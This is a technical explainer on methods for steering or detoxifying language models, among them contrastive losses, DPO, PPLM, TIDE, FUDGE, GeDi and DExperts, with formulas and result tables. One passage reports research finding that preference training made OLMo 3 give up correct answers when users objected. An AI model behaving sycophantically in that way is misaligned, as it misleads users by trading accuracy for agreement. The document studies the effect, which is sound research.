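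Suppose the rude reply has a log-probability of −40 and the polite one −42, with γ = 20, the value used for toxicity. The loss is 20 − 40 + 42 = 22. If an update moves the log-probabilities to −45 and −41, the loss falls to 16. It reaches zero when the rude reply's log-probability is 20 below the polite one's, which makes the rude reply about 485 million times less probable. Because the loss depends only on the probabilities of whole replies, training can concentrate on the few words that make a reply rude. An older method called unlikelihood training lowers the probability of every token in an unwanted text, including harmless words such as "the".

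To build the pairs, the model generates 20 continuations of each prompt, and a classifier labels each one as wanted or unwanted. The procedure ranks them by probability, most probable first, and matches each unwanted text with the most probable wanted text below it. For example, if there are six continuations and those ranked 1, 4 and 6 are wanted, the pairs are 2 with 4, 3 with 4, and 5 with 6. Text 1 is left out because it is already more probable than every unwanted text. Text 2 is not matched with text 6 because very improbable texts are often incoherent, and training on that pair would reward incoherence along with politeness.

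For toxicity, Zheng and colleagues used BlenderBot, a chatbot with 365 million parameters, and conversations in which people had tried to provoke a bot into unsafe replies. The toxicity column gives the chance that at least one of 25 replies is toxic.

| Method | Toxicity | Perplexity | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on non-toxic text only | 0.450 | 5.23 | 0.40 |
| Unlikelihood training | 0.453 | 6.32 | 0.42 |
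| GeDi | 0.187 | 7.10 | 0.14 |
| DExperts (expert and anti-expert) | 0.303 | 8.92 | 0.40 |
| Click | 0.084 | 6.48 | 0.49 |
| Click, random pairs | 0.105 | 6.48 | 0.49 |
| Click, paired with the least probable wanted text | 0.200 | 7.37 | 0.52 |

Ranked pairs did modestly better than random pairs here, but bad pairs more than doubled the toxicity. In the sentiment test, random pairs gave nearly the same control as ranked ones but noticeably worse perplexity (82.2 against 57.4 for positive text).

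That test used the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 and included prompts with the opposite tone. Click continued negative prompts positively 85.8% of the time, compared with 36.4% for DExperts, though DExperts had lower perplexity (45.8). However, the classifier that scored the results had also labelled Click's training pairs, which may have favoured Click. Human raters, who had no such connection to the training, found Click's text more positive than DExperts' in 46% of comparisons and less positive in 20%, a clear but less dramatic advantage. They saw little difference in fluency.

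Click can also work without a classifier. To reduce repetition, Zheng and colleagues labelled a text as unwanted if it scored below 0.75 on a formula for variety, as about 5% of human-written texts also do. Repeated word pairs fell from 69.2% to 20.2% in a small GPT-2, but the model became worse at predicting human text, with perplexity rising from 24.2 to 31.8.

### Toxic paraphrases as hard negatives

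If the toxic examples in a training set mostly concern immigrants and the harmless ones mostly concern gardening, a model can lower its loss by avoiding the subject of immigrants. A hard negative is an unwanted example that differs from a wanted one mainly in the attribute. "That's a stupid plan" and "Let's rethink this plan" have the same subject and roughly the same message, so the model is left to learn the difference in tone.

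Klein and Nabi (2024), in *Contrastive Perplexity for Controlled Generation*, used a language model to write both wanted and unwanted examples. They took harmless sentences from SafeNLP, a dataset about 13 marginalised groups, and asked an uncensored version of the 13-billion-parameter model Vicuna to paraphrase each one several times, both plainly and "in a very toxic way". An ordinary chat model might have refused to write the toxic paraphrases.

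The loss compares the perplexities of the two sets. Let φ(*x*) be the perplexity of a sentence and *c* the average perplexity of the harmless paraphrases. Each sentence gets a score for how close it is to that average, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the harmless sentences' share:

*s*(*x*) = exp(−|φ(*x*) − *c*|),

*L* = −log [ Σharmless *s*(*x*) / (Σharmless *s*(*x*) + α · Σtoxic *s*(*x*)) ].

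The weight α was 1.0 or 1.1. (The published score also includes a factor 1/τ, where τ is a temperature, but this factor appears above and below the line and cancels.)

Suppose two harmless paraphrases have perplexities of 10 and 12, a toxic one has 13, and α = 1. The average harmless perplexity *c* is 11, the scores are 0.37, 0.37 and 0.14, and the loss is 0.17. If an update moves the perplexities to 10.5, 11.5 and 15, the loss falls to 0.015 because the harmless perplexities are closer together and the toxic one is farther from their average.

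The formula rewards distance from the average in either direction, so it doesn't guarantee that toxic text becomes less probable. A toxic sentence that started at 9 could lower the loss by dropping to 7, which would make it more probable. Klein and Nabi describe the aim as raising the perplexity of toxic text, and in their tests it did rise. The perplexity of the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral rose from 5.04 to 7.94 on a fully toxic set of sentences, and from 3.03 to 3.59 on a non-toxic set.

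Training changed only a small set of added weights and took about an hour and a half on one graphics card. The researchers then gave each model toxic sentences to continue. They evaluated the outputs with a classifier called HateBERT and used a separate model to measure how similar each output was in meaning to its input, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical).

| Model | Toxicity before (%) | Toxicity after (%) | Similarity before | Similarity after |
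|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 33.1 | 4.3 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Llama-2-7B | 76.9 | 11.4 | 0.84 | 0.24 |
| Falcon-7B | 58.9 | 36.6 | 0.66 | 0.46 |

Mistral gives the best result. CHRT and Model Arithmetic, two earlier detoxification methods, reached 13.6% and 12.2% on the same model. The large drop for Llama-2 is less impressive, because Klein and Nabi associate a similarity of 0.3 or below with degenerate text. Mistral's harmless outputs could be evasive. After a prompt that stereotyped Mexicans as short, the trained model wrote of people who "are not sure if they can say that someone is short".

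Mistral lost little of its general ability. Its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 7.20 to 7.27, and most benchmark scores changed by a point or two. The largest drop was on a trivia test, from 71% to 68%.

Mistral needed both sets of paraphrases. Training on the harmless set alone raised toxicity to 65.1%, because the model copied more of its toxic input. Training only against the toxic set lowered toxicity to zero, but the model produced strings of single characters. These experiments varied the number of paraphrases but never replaced hard negatives with easy ones, so they don't show how much the hardness of the negatives contributes.

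### Who decides what is unwanted?

None of these methods contains a definition of toxicity. Each takes one from whoever, or whatever, sorted its training text.

| Method | Source of the unwanted text | What marks it as unwanted | What judges the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive prefixes | Web comments | Labels in the dataset | Perspective API |
| Click | The model's own replies | A classifier trained on human safety labels | The same classifier, and human raters |
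| Contrastive perplexity | Paraphrases by Vicuna | The request to be toxic | HateBERT |

Contrastive perplexity defines toxic text most loosely, counting a paraphrase as toxic if Vicuna was prompted to make it toxic. Insults that Vicuna doesn't generate never enter the training data, which Klein and Nabi list as a limitation. Click instead checks every example with a classifier, so it can inherit the classifier's errors, such as overestimating the toxicity of text that mentions a minority group. The model may then learn to avoid mentioning these groups at all, in addition to avoiding insults.

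### The same comparison with a reference model

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, also trains on pairs of preferred and rejected texts. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced it as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, a separate reward model learns to predict which answers people prefer, and the language model then learns to earn high rewards without drifting too far from a reference model, usually a frozen copy of itself from before this training. The best possible result has a known form:

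*p*(*x*) ∝ *p*ref(*x*) · exp(*r*(*x*) / β),

where *r* is the reward and a small β permits more drift. If the reward is the logarithm of a classifier's *p*(*a*|*x*), the second factor becomes *p*(*a*|*x*) with the exponent 1/β. This is the same combination of base model, classifier and strength setting with which controlled generation began, except that training now builds it into the weights.

Rafailov and colleagues solved this equation for the reward and substituted it into a standard model of how people choose between two options. The reward model disappears and the loss becomes

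*L*DPO = −log σ( β · [ log *P*(*y*⁺)/*P*ref(*y*⁺) − log *P*(*y*⁻)/*P*ref(*y*⁻) ] ),

where σ(*u*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*u*)). The quantity in square brackets is how much further apart the two texts are than they were in the reference model.

In the Click example, the polite and rude replies start with log-probabilities of −42 and −40 in both the model and the reference, so the bracket is zero and the DPO loss is 0.69. Any pair would start with this loss, however improbable its texts. After the same update, to −41 and −45, the polite reply has gained 1 and the rude one has lost 5. The bracket is now 6, and with β = 0.1 the loss is 0.44. Click requires a fixed final gap, so the starting probabilities matter and its ranking step selects pairs that start close together, whereas DPO subtracts the starting log-probabilities.

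The formulas are otherwise similar. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) shows that DPO and an earlier method called SLiC can both be written as functions of the same bracket. DPO applies a smooth logistic curve to it, and SLiC applies a hinge, a straight line that falls to zero and stays there. *AMaPO* (2025) lists both this version of SLiC and one without a reference model. The contrastive part of the second version has exactly the form of Click's loss, and Zheng and colleagues name SLiC as an inspiration for Click. With two contrastive prefixes, the loss *L*d equals −log σ of the difference between the text's two log-probabilities, which is the same logistic curve that DPO uses.

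The shape of the loss curve affects how long training keeps pushing wanted and unwanted text apart. A hinge loss stops pushing once a pair reaches the margin, as the gradients in *3D-Properties* (2024) show. With DPO, the push weakens but never reaches zero, so a model that already separates every pair can keep exaggerating the difference. The choice may matter little in practice, since Tang and colleagues found similar trade-offs between performance and drift across the losses they tested, after tuning the settings for each.

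Both kinds of loss can make the wanted text less likely, because they reward only the gap between its probability and that of the unwanted text. If the polite reply's log-probability fell to −45 and the rude reply's to −60, both losses would improve. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls this likelihood displacement and links it to pairs whose texts are similar, which makes it a particular risk with hard negatives. Click's additional training on wanted text offers some protection, but plain DPO has no such term.

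Klein and Nabi compared contrastive perplexity with DPO on Mistral-7B. Toxicity was 4.3% with their method and 7.4% with DPO, and DPO took 2.3 times as long to train. DPO's toxicity varied by about 3 points from run to run, as much as the difference between the methods, so there is stronger evidence that contrastive perplexity trains faster than that it reduces toxicity more.

### What developers use now

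DPO is much more widely used in 2025 and 2026 than these specialised losses. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on training models after pretraining, places preference tuning, such as RLHF and DPO, between learning from demonstrations and reinforcement learning. The open models OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 were both trained partly with DPO. Some developers skip preference training. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, which suits mathematics and code better than tone.

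Work on toxicity has also adopted DPO, still using closely matched pairs. Zhang, Jiang and Zou (2026), in *Cleansing the Artificial Mind*, have a model decide which sentences in its own output are toxic and rewrite them, then train it with DPO to prefer the rewritten version. The share of toxic outputs fell from 39.5% to 20.0% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 37.1% to 13.7% for Qwen2.5-7B. Perplexity more than doubled in both models but stayed below 5.

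The choice of pairs can have unintended effects. Half of OLMo 3's main preference data came from a shortcut called delta learning, which treats a large model's answer as preferred and a much smaller model's answer as rejected, without anyone judging the individual answers. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, measured how often the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 abandons a correct answer when the user objects. The rate rose from 12% before the DPO stage to 32% after it.

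The preference data contained no examples of a model giving in to users. But the large model gave in 22.5 times as often as the small one, and the trained model learned this difference from answers that looked neutral. Training on the delta-learning pairs alone gave a rate of 35%, and swapping the preferred and rejected answers gave 0.6%. Six other contrastive losses raised the rate at least as much as DPO did, while ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred answers produced less than half of DPO's increase.

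A contrastive loss therefore teaches the model any consistent difference between the two sets, whether or not the developer intended it. Generating both sets with one model, as Klein and Nabi did with Vicuna, should remove some of the unintended differences. Removing them afterwards is harder. Blank and colleagues filtered out up to 60,000 of the pairs that seemed most responsible for the model giving in, but it still gave in almost as readily.

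## How can a plugged-in classifier change what a frozen model writes?

PPLM, the plug-in method that Dathathri and colleagues introduced in 2019, steers a frozen GPT-2 entirely during generation, whereas contrastive training happens beforehand. At every token, a small attribute model scores the text, and PPLM uses the gradient of that score to change GPT-2's hidden activations so that the score rises.

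### Changing the stored past

To save time, the software that runs a transformer stores the key and value vectors of earlier tokens instead of computing them again for each new one. Apart from the latest token, this store, *H*, is all that the model uses from the earlier text, so a controller that changes *H* can influence everything that follows. For each new token, PPLM goes through three steps:

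1. GPT-2 computes the probabilities of the next token, and the attribute model uses the result to estimate *p*(*a*|*x*), the probability that the text has the attribute.
2. A backward pass, the calculation that finds gradients during training, works out how each number in *H* affects log *p*(*a*|*x*). PPLM moves these numbers a short distance in the direction that raises it.
3. After 3 to 10 such moves, GPT-2 computes new probabilities from the changed store and draws a token.

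Let Δ*H* be the total change, which starts at zero. Each move is

Δ*H* ← Δ*H* + α · *g* / ‖*g*‖^γ, where *g* = ∇ log *p*(*a* | *H* + Δ*H*).

Here *g* is the gradient with respect to Δ*H*, ‖*g*‖ is its length, and α is the step size, which sets the steering strength. With γ = 1, the value used for sentiment, moves in each layer have length α, however steeply the score rises. The changed keys and values stay in the store, so they also affect later tokens.

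### A word list or a single layer

The simplest attribute model is a list of words about a topic, which needs no training. Its score is the total probability that GPT-2 gives to the listed words *wᵢ* as the next token:

log *p*(*a*|*x*) = log Σᵢ *p*(*wᵢ*).

The gradient changes GPT-2's activations, so related but unlisted words also become more likely. In one text steered toward science, "question" and "philosophers" appeared before the first listed word, "laws". Dathathri and colleagues compared this with weighted decoding, which multiplies the probabilities of the listed words by 11 but does not boost related words. Human judges found the intended topic in 47.8% of PPLM's texts and 35.7% of those from weighted decoding.

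A word list doesn't distinguish between different meanings of the same word. Given the opening "The pizza" and the topic of space, PPLM wrote about a restaurant with plenty of "seating space". The military list has more than a hundred words, including some with common non-military meanings, such as "leave", "major" and "company". This probably helps explain why only 27.2% of the military texts were on topic, the lowest share of the seven topics. Politics had the highest, at 69.4%.

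For sentiment, the attribute model is a one-layer classifier that estimates the probability of each sentiment from the average of GPT-2's output vectors over the text. The classifier should also take the next token into account, but sampling a token is a discrete choice with no useful gradient. PPLM therefore gives GPT-2 a blend of all the possible next words, weighted by their probabilities, and the classifier scores the text as if that blend were its last word. The classifier was trained on film reviews, but the experimenters also used it with openings such as "The potato" and "The lake".

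### Two brakes on the gradient

The gradient points toward a higher score, whether or not the text still makes sense. A classifier trained on ordinary sentences has not been trained on activations that no ordinary sentence produces, and it can give some of them very high scores. The problem is clearest with a word list, where the score is highest when all the probability goes to listed words. If the list contains science words, the text "experiment experiment experiment" would get a nearly perfect score.

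PPLM has two brakes to prevent this. The first is a penalty on the KL divergence between the steered and unsteered probabilities of the next token. PPLM multiplies the penalty by 0.01 and includes it when it computes the gradient, so each move balances the attribute against staying close to GPT-2. The second brake combines the two distributions in a weighted geometric mean just before drawing the token:

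*p*final ∝ *p*steered^0.9 · *p*unsteered^0.1.

The exponent on the steered distribution ranged from 0.8 to 0.95. Suppose GPT-2 gives "delicious" a probability of 0.5 and "perfect" a probability of one in a million, and steering raises "perfect" to 0.5 while leaving "delicious" unchanged. With an exponent of 0.9, the geometric mean gives "perfect" about 0.21 and "delicious" about 0.79. This limits the steering only mildly, since an absurd word would still appear about one time in five.

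Strong steering can make the text unreadable despite both brakes. Dathathri and colleagues continued "The potato" with the science list at nine strengths, with all other settings fixed. The text was readable up to α = 0.04, though not always true (one version called the potato a member of the onion family). At 0.05 it broke down into repeating "experiment". The main topic tests used α = 0.01.

The experimenters also made the topic updates less persistent, because a text about science needs a science word only now and then. They changed only the keys and values of the five most recent tokens. In some cases they also stopped the updates after 20 tokens, and in one of these the model wrote an ordinary paragraph instead of repeating "experiment".

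### Gradients against picking the best of ten

An attribute model can also help without gradients, through reranking. For example, GPT-2 can write ten texts, and the program can discard the repetitive ones and keep those the attribute model scores highest. Dathathri and colleagues tested gradients and reranking, separately and together, on seven topics and two sentiments. People judged whether each text had the intended attribute and rated its fluency from 1 to 5.

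| Version | Intended topic (%) | Intended sentiment (%) | Fluency, topic | Fluency, sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 alone | 11.1 | 19.3 | 3.60 | 3.54 |
| Reranking only | 15.8 | 41.5 | 3.68 | 3.65 |
| Gradients only | 46.9 | 39.6 | 3.39 | 2.79 |
| Both | 51.7 | 73.7 | 3.52 | 3.29 |

(The paper's running text swaps 11.1% and 15.8%, but the gains reported beside its table agree with the order given here.)

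Nearly all the control over topic comes from the gradients. Reranking alone controls sentiment slightly better than gradients alone, without their loss of fluency. Dathathri and colleagues explain that reranking works well when the attribute is already common in unsteered texts. Judges found 34.8% of GPT-2's unsteered texts negative, so a batch of ten nearly always includes a negative one. A topic that appears in one text out of nine gives reranking far fewer matching texts to choose from.

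This explanation doesn't fit positive sentiment, though. Reranking raised the share of positive texts from 3.7% without steering to 28.1%, a larger gain than for negative sentiment, which rose to 54.8%. If each unsteered text has a 3.7% chance of being positive, about 31% of batches of ten contain at least one positive text, so the classifier must have picked a positive text from most of those batches.

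Part of the difference probably arises because the program kept only the best of ten texts for sentiment but the best three of ten for topic. At a base rate of 11.1%, ten texts include an average of about 1.1 on the right topic, so even perfect selection could not have raised the on-topic share of the three kept texts above about 37% on average.

Using gradients alone lowered the fluency of the sentiment texts by three quarters of a point, although perplexity barely changed (42.1 before and 41.8 after). The full method's improvement over plain GPT-2 was also much smaller when measured by a separate sentiment classifier, from 52.2% to 78.8%, than when measured by human judges. The classifier presumably had to label every text positive or negative, so a neutral text had about an even chance of counting as a success, whereas the human judges could answer "neither".

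Weighted decoding did worst on sentiment. Here it multiplied each word's probability by the classifier's *p*(*a*|*x*), as in the earlier table of words about a meal. Judges found the intended sentiment in 18.9% of its texts, compared with 61.1% of PPLM's. Plain GPT-2 had scored 19.3% in the other test. The meal example assumed that the classifier could estimate how likely the *finished* text was to be positive, whereas this one could score only the words so far. PPLM's classifier has the same limitation, but PPLM's changes to the keys and values also influence later words.

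### The price of a gradient at every token

PPLM reduces training but needs more computation during generation. For sentiment control, it takes ten gradient steps per token, and each step runs GPT-2 forward and backward. It also generates ten candidate texts and keeps one after reranking, so each token of the final text takes a hundred steps. This is why PPLM was so slow in the tests of contrastive prefixes. Later methods such as GeDi do not use gradients during generation.

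Recent work on reasoning has revived the idea, using a reward model that scores answers in place of the attribute model. *KV-PRM* (2026) describes a system in which several language-model agents work on a problem in turn and pass on their stored keys and values. Applying gradient steps to these keys and values at each handoff raised accuracy on mathematics problems by 1.6 percentage points for Qwen3-4B and 1.2 for Qwen3-8B. Updating at each handoff takes much less compute than updating at every token.

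*∇-Reasoner* (2026) applies gradient steps to the logits instead. Most of its computation goes into running the language model and the reward model forward and backward, so it saves each gradient and reuses it until the most likely token changes at some position.

### Gradient steps on sparse features

PPLM changes thousands of numbers at once, and each may affect many unrelated properties of the text. Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas (2026), in *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features*, try to separate these properties with a sparse autoencoder. This small network converts an activation into a longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and then reconstructs the activation from the list. Ideally, each number in the list, called a feature, stands for one recognisable property.

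The method changes the queries at one middle layer of a model, using a separate autoencoder for each attention head. Queries determine which earlier tokens the model draws on, so changing them redirects its attention without altering the stored information.

The target is a prototype, the average feature list of training examples with the wanted attribute. The model first writes a complete draft, and the autoencoder converts the draft's queries into a feature list *z*. If *c*ⱼ is the prototype of class *j*, the score for the target class *T* is

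*P*(*T*|*z*) = exp(−‖*z* − *c*_T‖²) / Σⱼ exp(−‖*z* − *c*ⱼ‖²).

Gradient steps then change *z* to raise log *P*(*T*|*z*), the autoencoder turns the result back into queries, and the model generates its answer with them. Working out the gradient gives a simple expression:

∇ log *P*(*T*|*z*) = 2 · Σⱼ *P*(*j*|*z*) · (*c*_T − *c*ⱼ).

Each step is therefore a mixture of fixed directions from the other prototypes to the target. The draft affects only the proportions of the mixture and the size of the step. With two classes, a draft with a target probability of 0.27 gets a step proportional to 0.73, and one at 0.95 gets a step proportional to 0.05. This is close to adding a fixed vector, except that the size of the step depends on the draft.

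Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas tested the method on mazes written out as text, in which a model had to find a short path, a long one or a safe one that kept away from walls. They first fine-tuned each model on the task for one pass through the data and then froze it. These are the success rates for Qwen3-4B:

| Method | Short (%) | Safe (%) | Long (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt | 29.3 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
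| Fixed vector, sparse query features | 54.8 | 14.2 | 8.2 |
| Gradient steps, ordinary queries | 54.0 | 14.8 | 7.8 |
| Gradient steps, sparse query features | 55.5 | 15.2 | 8.4 |

The gradient steps beat a fixed vector on the same features by at most a point, as the algebra would suggest, but by 0.3 to 3.1 points on Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.1-8B. Steering also left about a fifth of Qwen's paths and more than half of Phi's invalid, for example because they ran through a wall.

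The second test used a less clear-cut attribute, the level of thinking shown in feedback on a student's C++ program, such as remembering, analysing or creating. There were six levels, so guessing would be right 16.7% of the time. Texts steered by the classifier had the intended level only 25.4% of the time according to GPT-4o and 27.1% according to Claude. The best fixed-vector method scored 22.2% with GPT-4o as judge and 25.0% with Claude.

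Results were stronger on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The score, which multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, rose from 0.675 to 0.741 for Qwen and from 0.737 to 0.793 for Llama. The method also changed the next-token probabilities much less than fixed vectors did. But this test used gradient steps on the ordinary queries, with no autoencoder, so it doesn't show whether the sparse features help.

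The best evidence that sparsity helps comes from a comparison with an autoencoder trained to keep its features small but not sparse. Steering with that autoencoder changed the distance to the other prototypes by 1.2 to 4.9 times as much as steering with the sparse one, so sparse features let the researchers change one attribute with less effect on the rest.

Unlike PPLM, this method never runs the language model backward, because its score depends only on distances between feature lists. Each output needed between 131 and 422 steps at the sparsity setting used in the main tests, but most of the extra computation during generation comes from producing the draft. A developer must also train one autoencoder per attention head in advance and collect labelled examples for the prototypes.

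### Estimating a gradient from scores alone

PPLM can use a toxicity classifier's gradient to make text less toxic, but only if the developer has access to the classifier's internals. Perspective API returns only a score. Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, estimate the gradient from such scores with a method called TIDE, which changes the prompt's input embeddings, the vectors that represent its tokens when they enter the model.

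TIDE adds random noise to the embeddings several times, lets the model continue each noisy version of the prompt and scores the continuations. Let *X* be the embeddings, Φ(*X*) the toxicity score of the continuation, *U*ᵢ a random set of changes, μ the size of the noise and *N* the number of tries. The estimate is

*g* = (1/*N*) · Σᵢ [ (Φ(*X* + μ*U*ᵢ) − Φ(*X*)) / μ ] · *U*ᵢ.

Suppose the original continuation scores 0.7, one noisy version scores 0.5 and another scores 0.8. A step against *g* moves the embeddings toward the first noisy version and, half as strongly, away from the second. TIDE gives every step the same length and limits how far the embeddings can turn from their original direction. It stops as soon as the continuation scores below 0.5.

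The test used 1,199 prompts that tend to provoke toxic text. The models had no safety training, and each generated three 20-token continuations per prompt at a temperature of 0.1. Toxicity in the table is the highest of the three scores for each prompt, averaged over all prompts.

| Model | Toxicity before | Toxicity after | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Seconds per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
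| GPT-2 Large | 0.591 | 0.156 | 4.13 | 5.53 | 4.4 |
| Gemma 2-2B | 0.547 | 0.151 | 3.36 | 4.57 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.341 | 0.144 | 4.28 | 4.20 | 2.9 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.572 | 0.184 | 3.54 | 5.21 | 9.0 |

With TIDE, the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation fell from 63.9% to 0.3% for GPT-2 and from 61.7% to 6.0% for Llama. These figures overstate the method's effect, because TIDE keeps going until the Perspective API score is below 0.5, and the test counts a continuation as toxic if its Perspective score is above 0.5.

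Saglam and Kalogerias therefore scored the same texts with another classifier, Detoxify. They compared TIDE with RAD, which adjusts token probabilities using a small trained reward model, at settings that gave similar perplexity. TIDE's average toxicity score was much lower than RAD's on Qwen (0.091 against 0.237) but nearly the same on Llama (0.123 against 0.127). RAD took about a second per prompt.

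Surprisingly, when the researchers converted the changed embeddings back into tokens, they recovered every prompt exactly. The shifts were too small to turn one word into another, but they still changed how the model continued the text.

It's less clear how much the gradient contributes. Each iteration on GPT-2 scores nine continuations, and prompts needed 3.17 iterations on average, so TIDE scores nearly 30 continuations per prompt. Some of the benefit may come from trying so many. Using more noisy versions per step makes the gradient estimate more accurate, but it did not steadily lower toxicity. Saglam and Kalogerias suggest that a rough direction is good enough. The PPLM experiments included a reranking test to separate the effect of selection from that of steering, but none of the six methods compared with TIDE just picks the least toxic of 30 continuations.

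The method needs more computation at higher temperatures, because two continuations of the same prompt can get very different scores by chance. At a temperature of 1, the researchers averaged over eight continuations for each score, or 72 continuations per iteration. No prompt then produced a toxic continuation in 25 tries, but GPT-2's perplexity rose from 7.66 to 13.98.

TIDE does not require its user to train anything, though the scorer it relies on is a trained classifier. Perspective API is about to close, so a user would need a different scorer, and TIDE can work with any that returns a number on a continuous scale. The user must also be able to feed vectors directly into the model, which rules out services that accept only text.

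## How can small language models steer a large one's choice of words?

PPLM and TIDE are slow because they search for better activations or embeddings during generation. Another approach takes less computation because it changes only the base model's next-token probabilities, using a second, usually smaller model. Weighted decoding already worked this way, but it failed to control sentiment in the PPLM experiments, where its classifier could score only the words generated so far.

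### The probability of the ending

Let *h* be the text so far, *v* a candidate for the next token and *a* the wanted attribute. For a single token, Bayes' rule becomes

*p*(*v*|*h*, *a*) ∝ *p*(*v*|*h*) · *p*(*a*|*h*, *v*).

The base model supplies the first factor. The second is the probability that the finished text will have the attribute if *v* comes next. It depends on everything the model might still write:

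*p*(*a*|*h*, *v*) = Σ *p*(*y*|*h*, *v*) · *p*(*a*|*h*, *v*, *y*),

where the sum runs over every possible continuation *y*.

Suppose that after "The meal was long" the review praises the food half the time and complains the other half, and that a classifier scores the two finished reviews 0.9 and 0.1. The sum is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, the same value "long" had in the first worked example. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁹⁴ possible continuations of 20 tokens, and each candidate next token needs its own sum, so a small model has to estimate the result.

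### Training on unfinished text

*FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) trains a classifier to estimate, from the start of a text, how likely the finished text is to have the desired attribute. Each labelled text becomes many training examples: its first token, its first two tokens and so on, all with the label of the finished text. The fragment "The meal was long" is therefore a negative example when it comes from a negative review and a positive example when it comes from a positive one. If half the reviews with this opening are positive, the classifier's best prediction is a 0.5 probability that the finished review will be positive.

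This is the probability needed for Bayes' rule, as long as the training texts continue in the same way as the base model's would. For their poetry experiment, Yang and Klein ensured this by training on ten million texts that GPT-2 had generated. During generation, FUDGE runs the classifier on each of the 200 most likely next tokens, multiplies the classifier's probability by the base model's, and samples the next token in proportion to the products.

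The poetry task was to complete the final couplet of each of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets, given the couplet's first line. The new line had to follow the metre, rhyme with the first line and end a sentence after exactly ten syllables. FUDGE used a separate classifier for each requirement and added the classifiers' log-probabilities, which assumes that the requirements are independent.

| Method | Meets all three requirements (%) | Perplexity |
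|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 alone | 0 | 44.3 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-2 | 21 | 55.8 |
| PPLM | 0 | 60.8 |
| FUDGE | 44 | 70.9 |
| Shakespeare | 45 | 333.8 |

(Shakespeare's low score reflects a strict automatic checker and a perplexity model used to modern English.)

In one couplet that had to rhyme with "fear", FUDGE could have written "clear" after seven syllables. It wrote "pretty" first, so that "clear" fell on the tenth. The comparison with PPLM is weaker evidence of the value of looking ahead, because PPLM's classifiers for metre and rhyme were very poor. Yang and Klein suspect that the relevant information is hard to extract from GPT-2's last hidden layer, which those classifiers used as input.

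### Two predictions for the whole vocabulary

FUDGE needs a separate classifier result for each candidate, which is why it stops at 200. Krause and colleagues avoided this cost in GeDi by using a language model as the classifier. They fine-tuned a 345-million-parameter GPT-2 with two control codes, one for wanted text and one for unwanted text. If *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ are the probabilities of a text under the two codes, and both kinds of text are equally common, then

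*p*(*a*|*h*, *v*) = *p*⁺(*h*, *v*) / [*p*⁺(*h*, *v*) + *p*⁻(*h*, *v*)].

A language model gives probabilities for all possible next tokens in one pass, so two passes, one per code, score the entire vocabulary. An ordinary classifier would need one pass per token, which for a vocabulary of 20,000 is about 10,000 times as much computation.

As with the contrastive prefixes, the comparison cancels what the two kinds of text have in common, so a word such as "cinematic", which is equally likely in positive and negative film reviews, gets no advantage. Krause and colleagues tested this by having models continue the openings of 50 book chapters. The fine-tuned model's own continuations did not read like books, but GPT-2 XL's did when the fine-tuned model guided it, and they still had the intended tone.

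To make the model a better classifier, Krause and colleagues trained it with a hybrid loss of the kind that the contrastive prefixes later used,

*L* = λ · *L*g + (1 − λ) · *L*d,

where *L*g is the next-token loss and *L*d the classification loss. With λ = 0.6, the model classified text more accurately but predicted it less well than with next-token training alone.

GeDi makes some further adjustments that have less theory behind them. It averages the log-probabilities over the length of the text so that a long text doesn't push the classification to an extreme. It also raises *p*(*a*|*h*, *v*) to a power above 1 (the recommended exponent for toxicity is 30), then filters out tokens with a low class probability.

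### Adding one model and subtracting another

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, skip the classification step. They fine-tune one language model on wanted text, the expert, and another on unwanted text, the anti-expert. At every token, the difference between their logits, *z*⁺ and *z*⁻, is added to the base model's logits *z*:

*p*(*v*|*h*, *a*) = softmax(*z* + α · (*z*⁺ − *z*⁻)).

In terms of probabilities, this multiplies each word's base probability by (*p*⁺/*p*⁻)^α, where *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ now refer to the next word only. The expert learned from complete texts with the attribute, so its predictions reflect how such texts usually begin and continue, although neither model estimates how the text will end.

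The table applies GeDi and DExperts to the three words about a meal. GeDi uses an exponent of 1 and equal priors, with no earlier text to take into account, and DExperts uses α = 1.

| Next word | Base | Expert | Anti-expert | GeDi factor | GeDi result | DExperts factor | DExperts result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 2.50 | 0.74 |
| long | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.57 | 0.31 | 1.33 | 0.24 |
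| awful | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.02 |

For "good", GeDi's factor is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.2) = 0.71, and the DExperts factor is 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5. GeDi's factor is a probability and can't exceed 1, so two words that both look positive get similar factors. The DExperts factor has no upper limit and favours "good" over "long" more strongly than GeDi's does.

GeDi also takes the earlier text into account, whereas DExperts uses the same α whatever that text is. If the earlier text is nine times as likely under the wanted code as under the unwanted one, GeDi's results (leaving out the averaging over length) become 0.54, 0.31 and 0.15, so the steering weakens. If it is nine times as likely under the unwanted code, they become 0.72, 0.26 and 0.03, nearly the same as with DExperts.

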